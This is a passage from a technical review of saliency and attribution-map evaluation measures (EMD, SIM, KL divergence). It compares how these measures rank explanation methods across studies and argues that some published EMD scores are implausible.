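| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| DeepLift | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.143 |
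| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.313 | 0.029 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| Score-CAM | 0.257 | 0.075 | 0.370 | 0.030 | 0.339 | 0.034 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.263 | 0.076 | 0.346 | 0.029 | 0.306 | 0.035 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.322 | 0.020 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.310 | 0.017 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.387 | 0.010 | 0.394 | 0.015 |
| SIDU | 0.908 | 0.032 | 0.819 | 0.016 | 0.719 | 0.029 |
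| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.823 | 0.017 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

On TXUXIv1, guided backpropagation ranks first by EMD but seventh by SIM, while Grad-CAM ranks sixth by EMD and second by SIM. LRP ranks second by EMD and first by SIM.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from −1 if one reverses the other to 1 if they are identical. The printed scores give a correlation between EMD and SIM of 0.69 on TXUXIv1, 0.83 on TXUXIv2 and 0.85 on TXUXIv3. The printed ranks give slightly different results because they contain several mistakes. On TXUXIv2, for example, the paper ranks SmoothGrad fourth by SIM, although eight methods score higher. On TXUXIv3 it swaps SmoothGrad and SIDU, which would raise the correlation to 0.89.

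Two measures can correlate highly overall and still rank methods of similar quality differently. On TXUXIv2, the first five methods in the table hold the top five places on both measures, and the large gap between them and the other eight produces most of the 0.83 correlation. The correlation is only 0.41 within the top five and 0.40 within the other eight. On TXUXIv3, most of the disagreement comes from one method, SmoothGrad, which ranks sixth by EMD and twelfth by SIM. Without it, the correlation would be 0.96.

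### Is noise the cause?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the reversals to noise, meaning faint values where the map should be empty. In their view, this noise affects SIM but not EMD. Backpropagation methods tend to produce noise, and the bright lines of TXUXIv1 make it worse, so these methods would score better on EMD than on SIM.

This can't be right for noise that is spread evenly over the image. Suppose a share $h$ of a map's mass is flat noise $F$ and the rest is a perfect copy of a ground truth $Q$ that is uniform over its target:

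$$P=(1-h)\,Q+h\,F.$$

The perfect part stays where it is, so

$$1-\mathrm{SIM}(P,Q)=h\,\big(1-\mathrm{SIM}(F,Q)\big),\qquad \mathrm{EMD}(P,Q)=h\,\mathrm{EMD}(F,Q).$$

Both losses are proportional to $h$, so two methods that differ only in their amount of even noise rank in the same order on both measures. The noisy map is half flat, so its loss is half the flat map's on each measure.

EMD and SIM can rank two methods in opposite orders only if the methods misplace mass by different average distances. Mass that two maps share need not move, so dividing EMD by 1 − SIM gives the average distance that the remaining mass travels. In their paper on generating datasets, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give 1 as the worst possible EMD, which implies that they divide distances by the image's diagonal. On that assumption, the misplaced mass on TXUXIv1 travels on average about 0.04 of the diagonal (7 pixels)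 for guided backpropagation and 0.25 (44 pixels) for Grad-CAM.

Noise spread evenly over the background would have to move more than 7 pixels on average to reach a shape. Even if six round shapes covered 2% to 6% of the image and were ideally spaced, the average distance from the background to the nearest shape would be 0.07 to 0.09 of the diagonal. If the EMD scores are correct, the errors of guided backpropagation must therefore lie close to the shapes. They could lie just outside the edges of a shape, where it interrupts the lines behind it. A network might well use those pixels to find the shape, although the ground truth counts them as unimportant. Guided backpropagation could also concentrate its mass on the outline of each shape and leave the interior nearly empty. SIM would penalise this heavily even if the map contained no noise. Reporting how much of the mass lies inside the target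 would distinguish the two cases.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected less noise on TXUXIv2, because its wood texture is not at maximum brightness, and the two measures did agree better there. But SIM rose for only two of the five leading backpropagation methods and fell for LRP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. The reversal disappeared mainly because the CAM methods' SIM scores fell, with Grad-CAM dropping from 0.084 to 0.029. The scores of all the other low-ranked methods fell too, most by about half. The shapes may have covered less of the image in TXUXIv2, which would lower the score of any spread-out map. A flat map's score would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

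The results on TXUXIv3 fit the noise explanation better. Almost every image in that dataset has a different background behind the shapes, so training should have pushed the network to ignore the background. SIM rose for all five leading methods, and for guided backpropagation it more than tripled.

### EMD scores that are too high

On TXUXIv1, RISE has an average EMD of 0.913, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 across images. A flat map's EMD cannot exceed 0.54 of the diagonal, and RISE maps are usually close to flat. Nishankar and colleagues measured how concentrated each method's maps were on a scale where 0 is perfectly even, and RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04 on all eight networks.

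In fact, no map could average 0.913 on such images. The worst possible map for a small shape puts all its mass in the corner farthest from that shape. If the shape's position is random, the average distance to that corner, as a fraction of the diagonal, is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\int_{1/2}^{1}\!\int_{1/2}^{1}\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\;dx\,dy\approx 0.76.$$

Adding more shapes doesn't raise this limit, because each shape's share of the mass moves no farther than that shape's farthest corner. Measuring distance in pixels wouldn't help either. RISE has a SIM of 0.031, so about 97% of its mass has to move by at least one pixel, and its EMD would be at least 0.97. The AIXI results have the same problem, since LIME with the fewest samples has an EMD of 0.872 on two tasks.

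Two mistakes could produce such scores. The first is comparing maps with unequal totals. The printed formula adds a penalty for any difference between the totals, so the penalty is zero if both maps sum to one. If someone scaled each map to a maximum of 1 and then divided by the number of pixels instead of by the map's total, a bright map would get a large penalty.

The second possible mistake is to compare the pixel values without their positions. This happens if a programmer flattens the two maps into lists and passes them to a one-dimensional EMD function that treats each number as a position on a line. The result measures how much the two sets of pixel values differ, and shuffling the pixels of either map wouldn't change it.

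To show how both mistakes would affect a ranking, we apply them to the example maps. We first scale each map to a maximum of 1 and divide the correct EMD by 9, the largest distance on the row.

| Map | Correct EMD | Unequal totals | Values without positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noisy | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shifted | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

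Either mistake ranks the shifted map first of the four, because it has the right number of bright pixels. If the positions are ignored, the shifted map gets a perfect score. The flat map's score rises to 0.80 because nearly all of its pixels are too bright.

Scores of this kind depend mostly on a map's average brightness, which fits the published results well. A RISE map whose pixels average 0.93 of its maximum would score about 0.91 against a ground truth that averages 0.02, whichever mistake was made. Scores would also vary little between images if the maps were almost equally bright. Gradient maps, which are dark except for a few pixels, would score close to zero.

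This would also explain why EMD seemed to ignore noise. Suppose the shapes cover 3% of the image, the map averages a fifth of its maximum there, and the noise elsewhere is 2% of the maximum. The noise adds only about 0.02 to the average brightness. But once the map is divided by its sum, the noise would hold 76% of the mass, and a correct EMD would count the distance all of that mass has to travel.

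The cause remains uncertain because the data release describes the images but not the scoring. A simple test would be to run a flat map through the original code. A correct EMD would be at most 0.54, while either mistake would give a value close to 1.

In the 2024 journal version, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues still conclude that gradient and backpropagation methods are more accurate than CAM and occlusion methods. If the maps summed to one when SIM was calculated, the SIM results are enough to support this on TXUXIv2 and TXUXIv3, where the same five backpropagation methods rank in the top five. On TXUXIv1, the conclusion depends much more on EMD, because three of those five methods rank below all three CAM methods by SIM.

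### One method on six tasks

The AIXI paper uses KL divergence and EMD to compare LIME's maps with the ground truth on six tasks. The tasks pair each of the two datasets with each of three labelling formulas: a weighted sum of the counts, a version with sine curves, and a two-class rule. The table shows the results for trained networks. Its last two columns give each score divided by the score of the baseline, LIME with the fewest samples.

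| Task | KL | EMD | KL / baseline | EMD / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, shapes | 1.672 | 0.0728 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Sum, shapes | 1.671 | 0.0734 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Two classes, shapes | 1.575 | 0.0679 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Sine, colours | 0.303 | 0.0784 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Sum, colours | 0.318 | 0.0854 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Two classes, colours | 1.297 | 0.0856 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

LIME does worse on every shape task than on any colour task when scored by KL divergence, but better when scored by EMD. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.6, and the task LIME explains worst differs between them.

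Much of this disagreement comes from comparing raw scores across different ground truths. The size and number of the shapes affect how hard it is to get a low score, and the effect is different for KL divergence and EMD. When the scores are divided by the baseline, the two-class colour task is the worst on both measures. The correlation rises to 0.09, so the measures no longer give opposite orders, but they still don't agree on the other tasks.

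Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also ran the tasks with the labelling formula in place of the network, and they report that the two-class rule gave the worst results on both measures. For the shape images this is true only of KL divergence, where its score of 2.34 was the worst of the six. Its EMD of 0.039 was the second best. I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from these EMD scores because the baselines include values that a correct EMD could hardly reach.

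### How closely the measures agree in other studies

In the 2016 gaze benchmark, the five measures that agreed with one another, including SIM and EMD, had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98. Bylinskii and colleagues are inconsistent about SIM, which they also list among the measures that rank models differently. They think EMD agreed with the rest partly because the gaze models of the time tended to miss a location completely rather than place it slightly wrong. Measuring distance adds less when most errors are complete misses.

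Comparable figures for explanation methods can be worked out from published scores. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Ranked | Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 methods on TXUXI, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | EMD and SIM | 0.69, 0.83, 0.85 |
| 9 methods on brain scans, Gjølbye and colleagues | EMD and mass outside the lesions, whole maps | 0.97 |
| The same 9 methods | The same measures, top scores only | 0.67 |
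| 6 methods on birds, faces and X-rays, Stefani and colleagues | JS similarity and Pearson correlation | 0.94, 0.99, −0.14 |
| 6 methods on each of 8 networks, Nishankar and colleagues | Pointing game and mass inside the outline | 0.32 to 0.97 |
| 8 methods on tissue images, Amorim and colleagues | 10 measures, average over all pairs | 0.03 to 0.41 |

The two rows for brain scans use the same scans, methods and measures, but dropping values below 0.9 of each map's maximum lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.67. The amount of agreement therefore depends on how researchers process the maps as well as on the measures. The negative value for X-rays reflects the reversal of MambaLRP and the frozen ViT.

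Apart from the X-rays, agreement is lowest in the 2023 study by Amorim and colleagues. They trained networks to find cancer in images of lymph nodes and compared eight explanation methods with maps from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by its similarity to learned examples. They applied ten measures, including SIM, KL divergence and Pearson correlation, but printed only each method's average rank over the ten. These averages still contain information about agreement. If all the measures gave the same order, the average ranks would be the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and if the orders were unrelated, the averages would all be close to 4.5. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, measures where the averages fall between those extremes:

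$$W=\frac{12}{k(k^2-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

Here $\bar R_j$ is the average rank of method $j$, $k=8$ is the number of methods, $m=10$ is the number of measures, and $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between pairs of measures. Across three networks, with four learned examples for each, $W$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.47, which gives the $\bar\rho$ values of 0.03 to 0.41 in the table. Because the measures agree so little, an average over all ten mainly reflects which measures the researchers included. Three of the ten are versions of the ROC area, so the average counts it three times.

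In the results of Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ on the standard Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, ranks last of six methods in the pointing game but second by mass inside the object's outline. Averaged over the eight networks, the rank correlation between these two measures is 0.71. Between networks, with the pointing game as the measure, the average rank correlation for the same six methods is only 0.28. Nishankar and colleagues calculated 0.35 for a larger set of methods. In their data, the choice of network affects the ranking more than the choice between these two measures.

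SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranks very differently across studies. It had the best average rank in the pointing game of Nishankar and colleagues, and Amorim and colleagues found that it was one of the two methods closest to ProtoPNet's maps. On TXUXI it never ranked above ninth of thirteen by SIM. These studies used different networks and images, so the measures can't explain all of the difference. Amorim and colleagues suspect that the reference map matters, because ProtoPNet's maps are smooth and SmoothGrad's are less fine-grained than those of other backpropagation methods. The TXUXI shapes have crisp edges, so a smooth map has no such advantage there.

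A map that does not depend on the network can also rank near the top. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a network to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They scored attribution maps on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. The best attribution map scored about the same as a blob in the centre of the image on pixel average precision, which measures how well a map ranks the edited pixels above the rest. But when they deleted the highlighted regions and recorded the change in the network's output, the best attribution map beat a random map and the blob did not.

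The ground truth in this test is also uncertain because it marks the region the tool was meant to edit. For one of the three tools, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside that region.

### Which reversals remain after equal treatment

Bylinskii and colleagues report that measures agree much more once gaze models have been adjusted for blur, scale and the tendency to look at the centre. A similar test for the example maps is to give them all the same blur. If a reversal then disappears, the maps' texture probably caused it. If it remains, the measures themselves give weight to different properties of the maps.

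The order of the sharp and noisy maps depends on the measure and on whether the maps are blurred. Without blur, SIM, KL divergence, JS divergence, chi-square difference and correlation all rank the noisy map higher, while EMD and mass inside the target rank the sharp one higher. After the blur from the earlier sections, only correlation still ranks the noisy map higher (0.94 against 0.83), because it is unaffected by a constant background. With the blur, KL divergence also no longer ranks the flat map above the sharp one.

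The shifted map still scores better under EMD, and the flat map still scores better under the measures that compare pixels one by one. The rankings differ because only EMD accounts for how far misplaced importance is from where it should be. A much wider blur on both maps could remove this difference, but only by letting nearby pixels count as matches, which would make the other measures behave more like EMD.

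When a map covers only part of a large object, the difference between SIM and mass inside the target also comes from the measures themselves. A small blur fills little of the rest of the object, so SIM stays low while nearly all of the mass remains inside. Blurring also will not remove the disagreement between JS similarity and correlation on nearly flat maps, because it makes these maps even flatter.

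The reversal of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM on TXUXIv1 can't yet be assigned to either group. That would first require a correct EMD for both methods, and then a new SIM calculation with the guided backpropagation maps blurred until they are as coarse as the Grad-CAM maps. If guided backpropagation then had the higher SIM, its fine texture would have caused its low original score. If its SIM were still lower, Grad-CAM would share more mass with the shapes even at the same resolution.

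## Choosing a measure on principle

Some reversals remain after equal treatment, so a researcher must still choose which measure to trust. One response is to score different maps on different measures. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, argue that no single map can do well on all the common measures, even if its maker knows exactly how likely people are to look at each pixel.

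### One density, several best maps

The argument concerns gaze prediction and separates three things that the field had tended to merge. A model predicts a probability density, which gives the chance that a fixation lands on each pixel. A map is a prediction derived from that density to do well on a particular measure. A measure scores a map against recorded fixations.

People's fixations vary, so nobody who submits a map knows which ground-truth map the benchmark will compare it with. The density gives the probability of each possible ground truth, and the sensible choice is the map with the best expected score. If that map differs between measures, anyone who submits a single map will lose points on at least one measure, however good the model is. The argument therefore depends on showing that the best maps differ.

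For KL divergence, let $Q$ be the uncertain ground truth and $\bar Q$ its average over all the possibilities. The expected score of a map $P$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar Q)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,P).$$

Only the last term depends on the map. It is zero when $P=\bar Q$ and positive otherwise, so the best map is the average ground truth. In gaze research, this average is the model's density blurred with the same Gaussian that turns fixations into a ground-truth map.

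SIM is one minus half the summed absolute difference between the maps. The median of an uncertain quantity has the smallest expected absolute difference from it, so if the map did not have to sum to one, the best choice at each pixel would be the median of the possible ground-truth values. When the ground truth comes from only a few fixations, most of these medians are close to zero, so the best map is sparse. Because the map must sum to one, there is no general formula for the best map, and Kümmerer and colleagues solve the problem numerically.

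### A target in one of two places

Suppose that exactly one pixel in the row of ten is important, either pixel 4 (with probability 0.6) or pixel 7 (with probability 0.4). The average ground truth has 0.6 on pixel 4 and 0.4 on pixel 7, so this average is the best map for KL divergence. The median is 1 at pixel 4 and 0 at pixel 7, so the best map for SIM puts everything on pixel 4. The table gives expected scores for three maps.

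| Measure | Better score | All on pixel 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Best masses on pixels 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | lower | infinite | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Pearson correlation | higher | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| JS divergence, bits | lower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| Chi-square difference | lower | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
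| SIM | higher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 |
| Mass inside the target | higher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 |
| EMD, pixels | lower | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1 and 0 |

A measure rewards stated uncertainty if its expected score is best when the map's masses equal the true probabilities. Statisticians call such a score proper. KL divergence is proper for this target, whereas SIM, mass inside the target and EMD favour a map that puts all its mass on the more likely pixel. If the probability of pixel 4 rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the best map for KL divergence would raise its mass there to 0.9, but the best map for SIM would stay the same.

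SIM can also favour overconfident maps. When the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a map with masses of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected SIM of 0.58, which is better than the 0.52 for a map that matches the probabilities. Its expected KL divergence is worse, at 0.98 compared with 0.67. JS divergence and chi-square difference fall between SIM and KL divergence, since their best maps exaggerate the likelier pixel only slightly.

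### The simulation and the benchmark

Kümmerer and colleagues tested the argument on an invented density, where they knew the true probabilities. They derived a map for each measure and scored all the maps against 1,000 samples of 100 fixations each. These are some of the results:

| Map derived for | ROC area | Correlation | KL divergence | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.897 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.541 |
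| Correlation and KL divergence | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.137 | 0.824 |
| SIM | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.253 | 0.828 |

All three maps come from the same correct density, yet their SIM scores range from 0.54 to 0.83. The map optimised for SIM scored only 0.003 higher on SIM than the map for KL divergence, and its KL divergence was nearly twice as high. How much a mismatch between a map and the measure used to evaluate it worsens its score therefore depends heavily on which measures are involved.

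The best map for SIM also depends on how many fixations each ground-truth map contains. In another simulation, a map optimised for ground truths with a single fixation scored 0.094 against them, while the blurred density scored 0.078. Against ground truths with 1,000 fixations, the optimised map scored 0.576 and the blurred density 0.922. The ranking of two maps under SIM can therefore change just because more people looked at the image, which matters for gaze maps from a single observer, such as the radiologist's.

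The main test used six gaze models and MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs that 15 people had viewed freely. Of these models, SalGAN and DeepGaze II show the effect most clearly. The middle columns give the scores for each model's density, and the last two give the scores for the map derived for each measure.

| Measure | SalGAN, density | DeepGaze II, density | SalGAN, derived map | DeepGaze II, derived map |
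|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Correlation | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
| KL divergence | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.386 |
| SIM | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.685 |

When the densities are scored directly, SalGAN scores best on three of these four measures. With derived maps, DeepGaze II scores best on all four and on the other three measures in the study. Kümmerer and colleagues conclude that all the rankings agree once each measure is computed on the right map. Their figures contain one exception, because BMS, an older model, beats another model, eDN, by 0.0004 on SIM but loses to it on every other measure.

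The derivation guarantees the best expected score only if the density is correct. For AIM, another older model, a blurred map scored better than the model's own density on a measure where the density should have scored best, because AIM's predictions were too sharp.

### Does an attribution map state a density?

The argument depends on uncertainty about the ground truth. If the ground truth is fixed, as planted importance is, its average and median are both the ground truth itself, and a perfect copy is best on every measure. The measures can still rank imperfect maps differently, as they did on TXUXI, but the differences don't come from a method's failure to represent uncertainty.

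An attribution map with 0.6 on pixel 4 and 0.4 on pixel 7 normally means that both pixels contributed, in a ratio of 3 to 2. If that is true, the ground truth has the same masses, and the map gets a perfect score on every measure. The map could instead mean that only one pixel contributed, with probability 0.6 that it was pixel 4 and 0.4 that it was pixel 7. KL divergence would then be the right choice because it rewards accurate probabilities. But attribution methods do not usually claim to give such probabilities, and dividing a map by its sum does not turn its values into them.

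An explanation could in principle include uncertainty. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution method returns a single answer for a given network and image, although retraining the network might change the answer. They leave open whether an attribution should be a distribution over possible attributions. A method that returned several maps with probabilities would fit the argument well, because a researcher could use them to derive the best map for each measure. A single map that sums to one doesn't contain the information needed to do this.

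### Adapting maps to measures

Adapting attribution maps may still help in practice by removing differences in blur or contrast that have little to do with which pixels a method identified. In the gaze benchmark, maps from different models for the same measure looked more alike than maps from the same model for different measures, so part of a raw score reflects a map's format.

The difficulty is finding the right adaptation. If a model already outputs a density, the adaptation can be derived from that density alone, without ground truth. But five of the six gaze models produced ordinary maps, so Kümmerer and colleagues first converted these maps to densities, much as in their 2014 paper. For each model, they fitted a non-decreasing curve and a preference for the centre to the fixations in MIT1003, the same dataset on which they scored the models.

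The table shows how a simplified version of this fitting would affect explanations. It uses the original ground truth, with 0.5 on each of pixels 4 and 5, and the best non-decreasing curve fitted separately to each of the four maps.

| Map | KL divergence before fitting | KL divergence after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.51 | 0 |
| Sharp | infinite | 1.10 |
| Flat | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Shifted | infinite | 1.61 |

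The infinite scores disappear, and the sharp map now beats the flat one, which seems right. However, the noisy map gets a perfect score even though 40% of its mass was on unimportant pixels. The best curve for the shifted map makes every pixel equal, so 1.61 is the score of a uniform map that the explanation method never produced. Fitting one curve per method over many images would give the curve less freedom to adapt to each map, but the score would still depend on both the explanation and the fitting.

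Adding a preference for the centre is harder to defend. In the 2014 paper, Kümmerer and colleagues found that many gaze models without this preference did worse than a baseline that ignores the image. The preference is legitimate in gaze research because people do look at the centre. In explanation research, it could raise a method's score merely because photographers tend to put objects there.

A curve can also change the ratio between two pixels' scores, and for methods such as LRP that ratio is part of the explanation. Researchers who adapt their maps should choose the adaptation on separate images and also publish the scores of the unadapted maps. A large difference between the two sets of scores would mean that the map's format strongly affected its score.

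### Choosing by the cost of errors

The alternative is to keep each map as it is and choose the measure that penalises the most serious errors. Bylinskii and colleagues take this approach for gaze models. Among other measures, they recommend normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), which averages a map's values at the fixated pixels, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean.

| Purpose | Recommended measures | Reason |
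|---|---|---|
| Detecting targets | ROC area, KL divergence, information gain | Missing a target is costly |
| Detecting targets when small shifts are acceptable | EMD | It takes distance into account |
| Compressing or cropping images | NSS, SIM | The size of differences in importance matters |
| Comparing maps that are not densities | Correlation or NSS | Few assumptions, and equal treatment of both kinds of error |
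| Comparing probability densities | KL divergence, information gain | Stated probabilities should be accurate |

Bylinskii and colleagues based these recommendations on the properties of the measures. They did not test the recommendations in applications, for example by checking whether the gaze model with the best SIM also produces the best compressed images, and they note that suitable datasets for this did not yet exist. Some of their reasons also matter less for explanations. They count EMD's computing time against it, but that is a smaller problem in a study of a few hundred maps.

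The general recommendation to use correlation doesn't suit attribution maps well. Correlation is unaffected by a uniform background, and it penalises a map for omitting pixels in an object mask even if the network never used them.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* shows how the choice of measure can follow from the ground truth. The framework removes one part of an artificial bird at a time, such as a wing, and records the change in the network's output. It assigns this change to every pixel of the part as its importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the test images are not unusual. Because the ground truth marks parts that affected the network, omitting one is an error, and KL divergence is a defensible choice. The paper's reason for also using SIM is weaker. Both measures ignore which pixels are neighbours, yet the paper describes SIM as preserving spatial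 structure and KL divergence as not explicitly accounting for it.

It might seem simpler to assign the costs directly. Suppose a false positive costs $a$ per unit of mass and a false negative costs $b$. After normalisation, the total excess and the total shortfall both equal $1-\mathrm{SIM}$, so the cost is

$$a(1-\mathrm{SIM})+b(1-\mathrm{SIM})=(a+b)(1-\mathrm{SIM}).$$

Changing $a$ and $b$ therefore never changes the ranking of the maps. Penalizing omissions more heavily requires a different kind of penalty, such as the logarithm in KL divergence, or weights that vary by pixel.

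Suppose pixel 5 belongs to a hospital's label on an X-ray, and an auditor sets a penalty of 10 per unit of missing mass there and 1 per unit of every other error. The total penalty is then 2.6 for the noisy map, 5.2 for the flat map, 5.5 for the sharp map and 6.5 for the shifted map. If every error had a penalty of 1, the sharp map would score 1.0 and the flat map 1.6. The higher penalty at pixel 5 puts the flat map ahead of the sharp one, as KL divergence does, but this penalty is finite and its size is open to criticism.

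### Baselines and chance-normalised scores

Whichever measure a study uses, readers need to know what counts as a poor score and what counts as a good one. Bylinskii and colleagues place scores between chance, meaning the score $b$ of a flat map, and a ceiling $c$. The share of that range that a score $s$ has lost is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{c-s}{c-b}.$$

In their test of deleted pixels, gaze maps with 75% of their salient pixels removed had an ROC area of 0.67. Chance is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.92, so the maps lost 0.25 of the usable range of 0.42, or 60%. The raw score may make this loss look smaller than it is.

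The ceiling is below 1 because different people look at slightly different places. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated it by using one group of observers to predict where another group of the same size looked, with 1 to 19 people in each group, and extrapolating to infinitely many observers. If the ceiling were 1, the loss would be 66%.

The choice of baseline matters even more. A blob in the centre of the image has a ROC area of 0.78, and a gaze map from a different photograph has 0.68. The damaged maps do worse than the blob and about as well as that gaze map. With the blob as the baseline instead of the flat map, the loss would be 179%.

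In another example, from the 2014 paper, Kümmerer and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts fixations than a flat map does. The average fixations of other observers gained 2.1 bits per fixation, the best model 1.29, and a baseline that ignores the image 0.89. The best model captured 62% of the available information when measured from the flat map, but only 34% when measured from the image-blind baseline. Both percentages are correct, but the second better reflects what the model had learned about individual images.

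Normalised losses are not interchangeable between measures. The maps that lost 60% of the range on ROC area lost 17% on EMD, 50% on correlation, 82% on SIM and 391% on KL divergence. Normalisation aligns the scales only at chance and at the ceiling, so a 50% loss on one measure may not be as serious as the same loss on another.

When importance is planted, the score of a perfect copy of the planted map is the ceiling. An object mask has no such obvious ceiling if the network uses only part of the object, because even the correct explanation may score badly. A study can still report baselines: a flat map to show the effect of target size, a centred blob to show the effect of object position, and an edge filter to show how much a method could gain by tracing outlines. Sarpong and Commey also ask for a check with randomised network weights. If an attribution map barely changes when the weights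 do, it is weak evidence about what the network learned.

### What a study needs to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the network, the output being explained, the method's settings, random seeds, uncertainty, and every step that changes the displayed map, such as taking absolute values, clipping or smoothing. It has no separate item for the ground-truth map or for the settings of a measure that compares the two maps, so a study that uses a distribution-based score needs to add these.

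| Part of the evaluation | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attribution map | Network and training data, class and output, method settings, number of random samples, seeds |
| Ground-truth map | How the researchers made it and what it marks; for gaze, the number of observers, their task and the blur |
| Normalisation | Order of steps, resolution, pooling, treatment of negative scores and all-zero maps, min–max scaling, blur, file precision |
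| KL and JS divergence | Direction, base of the logarithm, any epsilon, and whether JS is a divergence or a distance |
| EMD | Distance between pixels, any cap, resolution, solver, and the number used to rescale the result |
| Averages | Number of images, excluded cases, variation between images, and whether rescaling came before or after averaging |
| Baselines | Scores of a flat map and other simple maps on the same images |

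The details of the ground truth matter because gaze maps from different datasets may not be equivalent. Stefani and colleagues caution that their maps can be compared within each dataset but not between datasets, because the observers, equipment and tasks differed.

Small technical choices can affect results too. Kümmerer and colleagues found that storing DeepGaze II's density with 256 levels lowered its ROC area by 0.004. Spreading the values evenly over the available range first reduced the loss to 0.00004.

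When a paper omits a setting, a reader may still find it in public code. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, for example, omits its epsilon.

Even a complete description can differ from what the code does. Researchers can help readers catch such differences by publishing their code's scores for a few tiny maps. For JS, the sharp map should score 0.31 if the code returns the divergence in bits and 0.46 if it returns the distance with natural logarithms. For EMD, the shifted map should score 2 pixels, and a score of 0 would mean that the code ignores pixel positions.
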